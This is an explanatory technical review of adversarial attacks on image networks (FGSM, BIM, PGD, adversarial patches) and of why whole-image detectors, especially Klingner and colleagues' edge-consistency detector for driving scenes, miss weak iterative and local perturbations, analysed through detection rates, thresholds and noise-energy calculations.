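# Limits of whole-image adversarial detectors: weak iterative attacks and perturbations confined to part of the image

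## What is a whole-image detector, and how is its alarm threshold set?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong output. For an image, the attacker adds an array of numbers to the original, one for each colour value of each pixel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered this way. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier assign a picture to a class they chose, and got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on the 0–255 scale used in ordinary image files.

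An adversarial detector is a program that runs alongside a neural network and tries to tell whether someone has altered the input image. When it raises an alarm, a car's planning system, for instance, could stop relying on the network's output for that frame. Many detectors, called whole-image detectors, reduce the whole image, or the network's response to it, to one score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built one for networks that interpret street scenes. They noted that faint perturbations built up over many small steps could badly damage the network's output without raising an alarm, and that perturbations covering only part of the image might also go undetected. To catch these partial perturbations, they suggested running the detector on separate patches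 of the image, but they did not test this.

### The strength of a perturbation

Researchers write the strength of a perturbation as ε (epsilon), and they use the letter for two different quantities. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one, and $n$ the number of colour values in each. The first quantity is the largest change to any single value, and the second is the root-mean-square change over all of them:

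$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion by the root mean square, as did Klingner and colleagues. Most work on attacks instead limits the largest change to any pixel value, and some papers, such as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), report both measures. Many papers also scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a published strength of 0.031 means about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

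If an attack changes every value by exactly 4, ε is 4 under both definitions. If it changes only 1% of the values, each by 4, the largest change is still 4 but the root-mean-square change falls to 0.4. A reader who compares "ε = 4" across two studies therefore has to check which definition each one used.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. Some units in a network multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises such a unit's sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With $m = 0.01$ and ε = 1, the sum rises by 10 for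 a thousand inputs and by about 3,700 for a colour image of 192 by 640 pixels. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) cites an objection by Tanay and Griffin that the unit's ordinary activation also grows with the number of inputs.

### One large step or several small ones

The standard attacks all use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ is a number that is large when the network's output for image $x$ is far from the correct answer $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise that number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε:

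$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

This is a single-step attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned it into an iterative one, the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes a small step of size α, computes the gradient again on the altered image, and repeats:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

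The clipping function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is five steps for ε = 4.

For example, two colour values, A and B, both start at 100, with ε = 4, and the gradient at the clean image is positive for both. The gradient for A stays positive throughout the attack, but the gradient for B turns negative after the second step because changes elsewhere in the image have altered what the network responds to.

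| | Value A | Value B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, one step of 4 | 104 | 104 |
| BIM, step 1 | 101 | 101 |
| BIM, step 2 | 102 | 102 |
| BIM, step 3 | 103 | 101 |
| BIM, step 4 | 104 | 100 |
| BIM, step 5 | 104 (clipped from 105) | 99 |

FGSM uses only the first gradient, so it raises value B by 4, although by the end of the iterative attack a slight decrease does more harm. Both attacks had the same limit on the largest change, but the root-mean-square change over these two values is 4 for FGSM and about 2.9 for BIM.

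Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the third attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point in the allowed range. When the limit is on the largest change, this projection is the same operation as BIM's clipping. Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a random point inside the allowed range, which is the main practical difference from BIM. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

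Kurakin and colleagues found that even at the smallest strength they tried, ε = 2, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3. They also found that BIM did more harm than FGSM at every strength below 48. BIM and PGD, both iterative attacks, remain in standard use. The benchmark *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) applied PGD to 76 networks for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 8 made almost all of the networks fail completely.

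### Perturbations in one part of the image

So far the attacker could change every pixel. A local perturbation changes only part of the image, and there are two quite different kinds.

An attacker can restrict faint noise to one region of the image. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) define the region with a mask $M$ that is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is $x + M \odot \delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and the masked noise $M \odot \delta$ must stay within a limit ε. They solve for $\delta$ with PGD, as for a perturbation of the full image. The region need not overlap with the object that the attacker wants the network to get wrong. For example, noise on the road can make the network mislabel the cars. Networks that use a wide context around each pixel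 were the most vulnerable, in some cases to noise on less than 1% of the image.

The other kind is the adversarial patch, which Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The attacker replaces part of the image and may choose any pixel values there. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work against any background. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker is visible, but a bystander may well take it for decoration.

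The largest change to any value is almost uninformative for an adversarial patch, since it can be anything up to 255. The root-mean-square change still distinguishes a patch from faint noise confined to part of the image. Noise of ±4 on 1% of the values gives 0.4, whereas a patch that shifts 1% of the values by 100 gives 10, more than a faint perturbation of the entire image would.

### From many measurements to one score

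A whole-image detector takes measurements at many places in the image or in many layers of the network, combines them into one number, and compares that number with a threshold. The combining step is called pooling. Two common ways to pool the local measurements $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are to take their mean, which counts every measurement equally, or their maximum, which counts only the most suspicious one. A sum behaves like the mean as long as all images have the same size.

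Detectors differ widely in what they measure. Some examine the fine, noise-like detail of the image itself. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe one such detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel. It splits the pixels into principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much ordinary images vary along them, and looks for unusual weight on the low-ranked ones.

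Other detectors use the network's internal features, the intermediate values that it computes on the way to its output. Metzen and colleagues attached a small second network to a middle layer of a classifier and trained it on clean and attacked images to output the probability that an attack had taken place. In their version for larger photographs, the last steps average the detector's values over all positions. The pooling is even plainer in the detector of Nakka and Salzmann. At each location $j$ of layer $\ell$ it computes a confidence $C(x_j^\ell)$, which is high when the features there resemble those of some known class, and then simply adds these up:

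$$C(x^\ell) = \sum_j C(x_j^\ell)$$

A small classifier combines the sums from the different layers to decide whether the image is adversarial. A third group of detectors checks whether several outputs agree. For example, Klingner and colleagues' detector compares edges in the camera image with edges in the network's depth and segmentation maps.

### Placing the threshold

Choosing the threshold requires only images known to be clean. Klingner and colleagues compute a score for each one and place the threshold so that a chosen share of them raise an alarm. This share is the false alarm rate, which they set at 5%. Their score measures agreement, so low values are suspicious. One of their sets, from the driving dataset KITTI-2015, holds 200 images, so the threshold for a single score goes between the tenth and eleventh lowest values, and ten clean images raise an alarm.

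Setting the threshold on clean images has the advantage that the false alarm rate does not depend on any guess about the attacker. However, if the detector is later used with a different camera or in different weather, the clean scores may shift and change that rate. The rate is also subject to chance, and a threshold set from 200 images with a nominal rate of 5% can easily have a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 8%. 200 images are also too few to set a very strict threshold, because each one accounts for half a percentage point.

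Practical use seems to require stricter thresholds. Carlini and Wagner expect a defender would probably need a false alarm rate well below 1%. Klingner and colleagues' network and detector process 20 frames a second, so at a 5% false alarm rate they would produce one false alarm per second on average, although the alarms would tend to cluster in real driving because neighbouring frames look alike.

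When a detector votes among several scores, the individual thresholds alone do not determine its overall false alarm rate. If three scores each flag 5% of clean images and an alarm requires two of them, the combined rate is only about 0.7% when their errors are independent, but 5% when the errors always fall on the same images. The designer therefore has to check the false alarm rate of the final decision.

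### Detection rate, ROC curve and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm. It is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every image catches every attack. It also applies only to the attack tested. The attacks described above are designed only to fool the network. The rate can be much lower for adaptive attacks, which are also designed to evade the detector.

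A threshold that catches more attacked images also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

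A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate at the threshold used in practice. For FGSM at ε = 4 on KITTI-2015, the detector of Klingner and colleagues catches about 90% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 20%, but only 42% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Joining these two points and the ends of the ROC curve with straight lines still gives an AUROC of about 0.87. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to the total. A detector that caught nothing up to a false alarm rate of 5%, and everything beyond it, would reach 0.95. Klingner and colleagues report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate of 5% partly because they find them easier to interpret than the AUROC.

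Accuracy on a mixed set of images has a similar drawback. Metzen and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%. But a detector could reach 80% on such a set by catching 80% of attacks with false alarms on 20% of clean images, or by catching 65% of attacks with false alarms on 5%, so this accuracy cannot be compared directly with a detection rate at a fixed threshold.

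## What did the study of detection in driving networks find?

Klingner and colleagues worked with a neural network that takes a camera image and estimates each pixel's class, such as road, car or pedestrian, and its distance from the camera. In an ordinary street scene, the image and the two output maps share many outlines. Where a car ends and the road behind it begins, the class changes, and usually the distance jumps and the colour changes too. An attack that corrupts the maps tends to break this agreement, so the detector measures how well the outlines match and raises an alarm when they match poorly.

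Most earlier detectors were built for image classifiers, which give one label per image and so offer little to cross-check. Many of these detectors needed an additional detection network. Klingner and colleagues could compare a segmentation map with a depth map, which both hold a value for every pixel, without training a second network.

### Extracting the edges

The network's shared encoder turns the image into internal features, and its two decoders turn those features into the two maps. Klingner and colleagues trained the segmentation decoder on 2,975 labelled images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. They trained the depth decoder on about 29,000 video frames from KITTI, without using measured distances. The training procedure uses the predicted depth to reconstruct a video frame from neighbouring frames, and penalises any mismatch with the real frame.

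An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels. The detector computes it separately in the vertical and the horizontal direction. For pixel $i$ and direction $n$, the edges in the image $x$, the segmentation map $m$ and the depth map $d$ are

$$e^{(x)}_{i,n} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |\partial_n x_{i,c}| \qquad e^{(m)}_{i,n} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the class changes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad e^{(d)}_{i,n} = |\partial_n \tilde\eta_i|$$

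Here $\partial_n$ is the difference from the neighbouring pixel, $c$ runs over the three colours, and $\tilde\eta$ is the inverse depth divided by its average over the image. Using the inverse gives more weight to nearby objects. A jump from 5 to 10 metres changes the inverse depth by 0.1, but one from 50 to 55 metres changes it by only about 0.002.

### Comparing the edges with SSIM

The detector compares two sets of edges using the structural similarity index (SSIM). Wang, Bovik and colleagues developed it in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to predict how good a distorted picture looks to people. The usual measure at the time was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, which does not depend on how the errors are arranged. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210. A version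 with slightly shifted brightness looked almost perfect and had an SSIM of 0.99, while a blurred version looked much worse and had an SSIM of 0.71.

SSIM multiplies three comparisons between two small areas $a$ and $b$, one of their average brightness, one of their contrast and one of their structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b + C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{ab} + C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b + C_3}$$

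$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in each area, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two areas, and the small constants $C$ prevent division by zero. The last factor is essentially the correlation between the two areas. SSIM is 1 for identical areas, around 0 for unrelated ones, and negative when one area tends to be high where the other is low.

For example, a strip of four pixels with a single edge, (0, 0, 1, 0), has an SSIM of 1 when compared with itself. Ignoring the constants, its SSIM is 0.64 when compared with a strip whose edge is twice as strong, (0, 0, 2, 0), and −0.33 when compared with one whose edge has the same strength but sits one pixel to the left, (0, 1, 0, 0). A misplaced edge therefore lowers SSIM much more than an edge of the wrong strength.

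The SSIM of two complete images is normally the average over many such small areas, which makes the detector a whole-image detector. It computes three values per image, comparing the image with the segmentation, the image with the depth, and the segmentation with the depth. On clean KITTI images these average only 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44, partly because shadows and textures create edges in the photograph where neither the class nor the distance changes. A value such as 0.3 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the values for clean images. The detector has a separate threshold for each of the three values and raises an alarm if at least two are below their thresholds.

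### Training the network to agree with itself

If clean images already match poorly, an attack has little agreement left to destroy. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards matching edges:

$$J^{\text{tot}} = J^{\text{seg}} + J^{\text{depth}} + \mu J^{\text{con}}, \qquad J^{\text{con}} = 1 - \frac{1}{6N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{(k,\kappa)}\sum_{n} \mathrm{SSIM}_i\big(e^{(\kappa)}_{n}, e^{(k)}_{n}\big)$$

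The sums run over all $N$ pixels, the three pairs and the two directions, with SSIM computed on 3-by-3-pixel areas. The weight $\mu$ sets how much the agreement counts relative to accuracy. During training, the segmentation edges come from the class probabilities, because the final labels jump from one class to another and have no useful gradient.

Increasing one of the three kinds of agreement can reduce another. When Klingner and colleagues rewarded only the match between image and depth, with a weight of 0.01, that match rose from 0.34 to 0.52, but the match between segmentation and depth fell from 0.41 to 0.24. Rewarding all three with a weight of 0.003 improved each by 0.01 to 0.03. The network lost little accuracy. Its segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 50.1% to 51.6%, and its average relative depth error rose from 9.9% to 10.1%.

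They then removed or replaced parts of the method and measured the detection rate again. The figures below are percentages for the single-step attack FGSM at a false alarm rate of 5%. Averages cover six attack strengths from ε = 1 to 32.

| Version | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | KITTI, average | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42 | 97 | 59 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
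| Without the consistency loss | 35 | 70 | 53 | 82 | 100 | 70 |
| Mean absolute difference instead of SSIM | 15 | 58 | 48 | 45 | 100 | 60 |
| Edges reduced to present or absent | 12 | 38 | 44 | 27 | 86 | 54 |

The averages understate the differences between versions, because every version detects almost nothing at ε = 1 and almost everything at ε = 32. At ε = 4, replacing SSIM with a plain difference cuts the detection rate by more than half on both datasets. Converting the image and depth edges to binary maps that keep only the strongest 5% lowers the rate even more. A faint perturbation presumably changes the strength of many edges slightly without removing them, and a binary map discards that information.

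The effect of the consistency loss is harder to interpret. It raised the average match on clean images by at most 0.03, yet detection on KITTI at ε = 8 rose from 70% to 97%. Klingner and colleagues take this to confirm that a high initial match helps. But the loss may also have narrowed the spread of clean scores, or made the maps degrade more visibly under attack, and either change would help detection without changing the average much. They ran these comparisons only with FGSM, so it is unclear how much each part contributes against iterative attacks.

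### Detection rates by attack and strength

The main results cover FGSM and the two iterative attacks, BIM and PGD, on 200 KITTI-2015 images and 500 Cityscapes images. The attacks target only the segmentation map. The figures are detection rates in percent, again at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Dataset and attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
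| KITTI, BIM | 6 | 7 | 28 | 74 | 98 | 99 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, BIM | 10 | 38 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At ε = 1 on KITTI, the detector flags attacked images about as often as clean ones. Detection rises steeply as ε increases, but the rise comes at a larger ε for iterative attacks. At ε = 8 on KITTI, the detector catches 97% of FGSM images but only 71% of PGD images.

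Part of this gap may come from how Klingner and colleagues measured attack strength. They define ε as the root-mean-square change, but they ran the attacks with the original settings, which for BIM and PGD limit the largest change. If ε in the table is that limit, the iterative perturbations had a smaller root-mean-square change than the FGSM ones in the same column.

With 200 images, the KITTI rates are also fairly uncertain. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is

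$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For PGD at ε = 4 on KITTI this gives 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% range around 31% is about 25% to 37%. At ε = 8 the range is about 65% to 77%. The three-point difference between BIM and PGD at ε = 4 could therefore easily be chance, while the gap between FGSM and PGD at ε = 8 is far too large to be chance. On Cityscapes the range around 85% is narrower, about 82% to 88%.

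These ranges do not include error in the threshold. Klingner and colleagues set the threshold using the clean versions of the same images they then attacked, and chose the weight of the consistency loss using the KITTI validation images. A threshold that was too low or too high would shift all the KITTI rates together.

PGD detection on KITTI falls from 96% at ε = 16 to 91% at ε = 32. This drop of ten images out of 200 could be partly chance. The rate also falls, from 98% to 93%, when the attack targets both maps at once, but this is weak confirmation because the two runs share the same images. Even so, the results suggest that a stronger attack may not always be easier to detect.

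### Why the two datasets may differ

PGD at ε = 4 escapes detection in 69% of KITTI images but only 15% of Cityscapes images. This difference is too large to be sampling error. Tuning cannot explain it either, because Klingner and colleagues made their design choices on KITTI and applied the detector to Cityscapes unchanged, which should, if anything, have made detection better on KITTI.

The gap remains when PGD attacks the depth map instead, with detection rates at ε = 4 of 16% on KITTI and 75% on Cityscapes. Random noise of the same strength produces a similar gap, triggering alarms on 49% of KITTI images and 99% of Cityscapes images. This suggests that the cause lies more in the images, or in how the network handles them, than in anything specific to adversarial attacks.

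Beyond that, the explanations are conjecture. The segmentation decoder was trained only on Cityscapes, so its maps are probably cleaner there. If that makes the clean scores vary less, the threshold can be closer to their average, and a smaller drop triggers an alarm. However, the depth decoder was trained only on KITTI, which should have the opposite effect, so this explanation works only if segmentation quality matters more than depth quality.

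Image size is another possible explanation. If the Cityscapes images were larger at the network's input, each SSIM value would average over more places, which would tend to reduce chance variation between clean images. The attacker would also have more values to change, so the same ε could do more damage and leave a clearer trace. Comparing the spread of clean scores on the two datasets, with images cropped or scaled to the same size, would help separate these explanations.

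At ε = 4, the detection rate depends more on the dataset than on whether the attack is FGSM or PGD, so one cannot assume the same rate for a new camera or city.

### The limits that the authors state

Klingner and colleagues give PGD at ε = 4 as an example of a weak iterative attack that evades the detector, and the results in the table above support this. They expect that local perturbations could also evade it, which is reasonable because the detector's score averages over the image, but they did not test this. Every attack in their experiments could alter the entire image, and they tried neither faint noise confined to one region nor an adversarial patch.

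They also compared their detector with a baseline method by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and inferred that difficulty with weak perturbations is a general limitation of detection. The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison covers only one other method, one dataset (Cityscapes) and one attack (FGSM), which is not iterative. Their own detector already catches every FGSM image on Cityscapes at ε = 4, so any weakness the two methods share there can only appear at ε = 1 or 2. The comparison did not test whether other detectors also miss PGD at ε = 4.

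### How strong an attack must the network withstand?

Klingner and colleagues propose relying on the detector only for strong perturbations and making the network itself withstand weak ones, for instance through more robust training. They put the boundary at a strength of about ε = 4 to 8, reasoning that the detector reliably catches all perturbations from ε = 8 upwards.

Their results support this for Cityscapes but not for KITTI. Their tables print detection rates of at least 90% in bold, which is a convenient standard for "reliably". By that standard, the detector reliably detects BIM and PGD from ε = 8 on Cityscapes, but only from ε = 16 on KITTI. At ε = 8 on KITTI, it misses 26% of BIM images and 29% of PGD images. If a network could withstand attacks only up to ε = 8, perhaps a quarter of iterative attacks just above that strength would both succeed and go undetected.

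The boundary also depends on the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate below 5%, the detector would miss more weak attacks, and the network would have to withstand stronger attacks. All the attacks covered the full image, so a boundary expressed in ε gives no assurance about local perturbations, whatever their strength.

### Has anyone tested the patch-by-patch suggestion?

Klingner and colleagues left it untested, and as of October 2026 no one else appears to have published a test. The closest follow-up, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), cites the problem with local perturbations and proposes a different remedy. Their method compares the outputs of an object detection model, which draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object with a mask. A box and a mask count as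 consistent if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%.

Their score combines the share of boxes that have a matching mask, $C_{\text{det}}$, with the share of masks that have a matching box, $C_{\text{seg}}$:

$$C = \frac{2\, C_{\text{det}}\, C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}$$

A low score raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images, using 40-step PGD attacks that could change each value by at most 16. The AUROC was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. It fell as they reduced the limit towards 1, so weak attacks remained harder to detect. At a limit of 4, one of their object detection models had already lost more than a third of its mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy for such models.

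Chen and colleagues say their method works wherever the perturbation lies in the image. Their evidence for local perturbations is one physical test, in which they printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detection model missed the sign, the segmentation model still found it, and the detector logged an alarm. They don't report a detection rate across many signs or scenes, and the pattern targeted only one of the two models.

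Their score counts objects instead of averaging over pixels, but it still pools over the entire image. Suppose a scene contains two objects and an attack hides one of them from the object detection model. The remaining box has a matching mask, but only one of the two masks has a matching box, so the score falls from 1 to 0.67. In a street with 20 objects, hiding one lowers the score only to 0.97. One of their pairs of models averaged 0.91 on clean images, so an attack that hides a stop sign in such a street could easily go unnoticed.

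## Why do weak iterative attacks escape detection?

Many detectors look for the fine noise that an attack adds to an image. But ordinary images also contain fine detail, and the amount differs greatly between scenes. A street lined with trees has far more than an empty motorway under a clear sky. A weak perturbation can add less than the usual difference between two such scenes, so the detector's score stays within its normal range. Iterative attacks are even harder to detect because they need less noise to have the same effect.

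### How much does an attack add to the score?

Consider a detector that filters out the smooth parts of an image and averages the squares of the values that remain. This average, $S$, measures noise energy. Let $r_i$ be the filtered value at position $i$ of the clean image, and $\delta_i$ the change that the attack makes there. If the filter lets the whole perturbation through, the score of the attacked image is

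$$S' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i + \delta_i)^2 = S + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2$$

The last term is ε², where ε is the root-mean-square change. The products in the middle term are positive where the perturbation and the image detail have the same sign, and negative where the signs differ. If the perturbation is independent of the detail, these products nearly cancel, so the attack raises the score by about ε².

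Clean scores vary for two reasons. Random noise in the individual pixels moves the score up or down slightly, and different scenes contain different amounts of detail. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between scenes and $c$ is a constant that depends on the pixel noise, the variance of the clean scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \tau^2 + \frac{c}{n}$$

Pixel noise averages out over many pixels. A colour image of 192 by 640 pixels has 368,640 values, and normally distributed noise with a mean square of 50 would typically shift its score by only about 0.12. If the camera always filmed the same motionless scene, the detector could easily catch a perturbation of ε = 1, which raises the score by 1. But differences between scenes do not average out. A tree-lined street, for example, has a lot of detail almost everywhere, so its score would still be atypical at a higher resolution.

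The separation $d$ is the increase in the score divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores:

$$d = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + c/n}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}$$

Halving ε therefore divides the separation by four. Suppose $\tau$ is 20 and the clean scores follow a normal distribution. Five percent of clean scores then lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, so the detector sets its threshold there. It catches a share $\Phi(d - 1.645)$ of attacked images, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

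| ε | Increase in score | Separation | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 3.2 | 94% | 81% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 7% | 2% |

The value of 20 is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the attack shifts the scores without changing their spread, and that the scores are normally distributed. Real energy scores cannot fall below zero and probably have a long upper tail of very detailed images. An exponential distribution has such a tail. With the same standard deviation, it would give detection rates of 100%, 11% and 6% at 5% false alarms, making the drop from ε = 8 to ε = 4 even steeper.

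A better detector could reduce $\tau$ by correcting for the amount of detail in each scene. But to catch attacks of ε = 4 as reliably as attacks of ε = 8, it would have to reduce $\tau$ from 20 to 5.

Klingner and colleagues' detector compares edges instead of measuring noise energy, so the formula does not apply to it directly. However, its detection rate on KITTI also falls steeply as ε decreases from 8 to 2.

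### Why iterative attacks add less noise than FGSM

FGSM's root-mean-square change is nearly equal to the limit on the largest change. Only pixel values already close to 0 or 255, and those where the gradient is exactly zero, move by less than the limit.

An iterative attack can leave many values well inside the limit. With the settings of Kurakin and colleagues, BIM at a limit of 4 takes five steps of size 1. A value ends at a distance of 4 only if the gradient points the same way at all five steps. One step in the other direction leaves it at 3, and two leave it at 1. If the directions were random, the root-mean-square change would be about 2.1, and the noise energy would be 4.4 instead of 16. This would lower the detection rate in the example above from 20% to 8%. Real gradients are presumably between completely random and completely consistent.

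Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, offers a measurement to compare this with. His detector adds up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels and divides the total by the sum of the squared pixel values:

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{energy of the brightness differences}}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2}$$

Dividing by the pixel values makes the score independent of overall brightness. The detector requires no training and no access to the network under attack, and its running time is proportional to the number of pixels.

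Corbino attacked a photograph of peppers with FGSM and 20-step PGD, both at a limit of 16. FGSM raised the score to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how many neighbouring pixels the calculation used. PGD raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times, even though it fooled the classifier with close to 100% confidence.

In the simplest version of the calculation, the score rose from 0.0229 to 0.0937 under FGSM and to 0.0445 under PGD. PGD therefore added about 30% as much energy as FGSM, and the ratio is almost the same in the other versions. If the two perturbations had the same mix of fine and coarse patterns, PGD's root-mean-square change was about 9, compared with 16 for FGSM. This is only an estimate, because PGD's pattern may have been smoother and because the detector converts images to greyscale, so changes to different colours can partly cancel. In the energy example, a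 reduction to 30% would lower the detection rate at ε = 8 from 94% to about 25%.

The test covers a single image, so it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. An attack that doubles the score is detectable only if the scores of clean images differ by less than a factor of two, and the scores for photographs of foliage and of a plain wall could easily differ by more. The margin would also shrink quickly for weaker attacks. If the added energy is proportional to ε², the scores at a limit of ε = 4 would be about 1.2 times the clean value for FGSM and less than 1.1 times for PGD. Corbino also added a smooth wave pattern with the same maximum change of 16, and the score stayed within 1% of its clean value, so the score depends on how fine a pattern is as well as how strong it is.

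### More damage for the same noise

Iterative attacks also use their noise more effectively. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, found that a segmentation network mislabelled 2.9% of pixels on clean images from VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Limit on the largest change | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.8% | 56.7% |
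| 8 | 17.9% | 74.9% |
| 16 | 16.7% | 81.0% |

The iterative attack (BIM) did more than three times as much damage at a limit of 4 as FGSM did at a limit of 16, although FGSM at 16 adds at least 16 times as much noise energy. FGSM's damage does not grow with the limit, probably because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens further away.

The comparison between the two kinds of attack therefore depends on how the size of the change is measured. With the same limit on the largest change, the iterative attack adds less noise and is harder to catch. With the same root-mean-square change, an energy score should catch both about equally often, but the iterative attack still does more damage.

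*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of a detector based on the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine. The detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, trained to tell clean from attacked images by the strengths of these patterns. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 0.3% of FGSM images but 12.7% of BIM images and 11.7% of PGD images.

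The false alarm rates differed too. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of attacked images the detector catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of false alarms. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the F1 scores imply false alarm rates of about 21% for the FGSM detector and 35% to 36% for the BIM and PGD detectors. The iterative attacks were therefore harder to detect on both counts.

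The difference nearly disappeared when Lorenz and colleagues applied the same analysis to the classifier's internal features. This version missed less than 1% of images for all three attacks. The image-only detector also improved at 64 by 64 pixels, with its miss rate for BIM falling to 3.3%. This fits the idea that larger images helped detection on Cityscapes, though here the photographs differed only in size.

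### How damage can come before evidence

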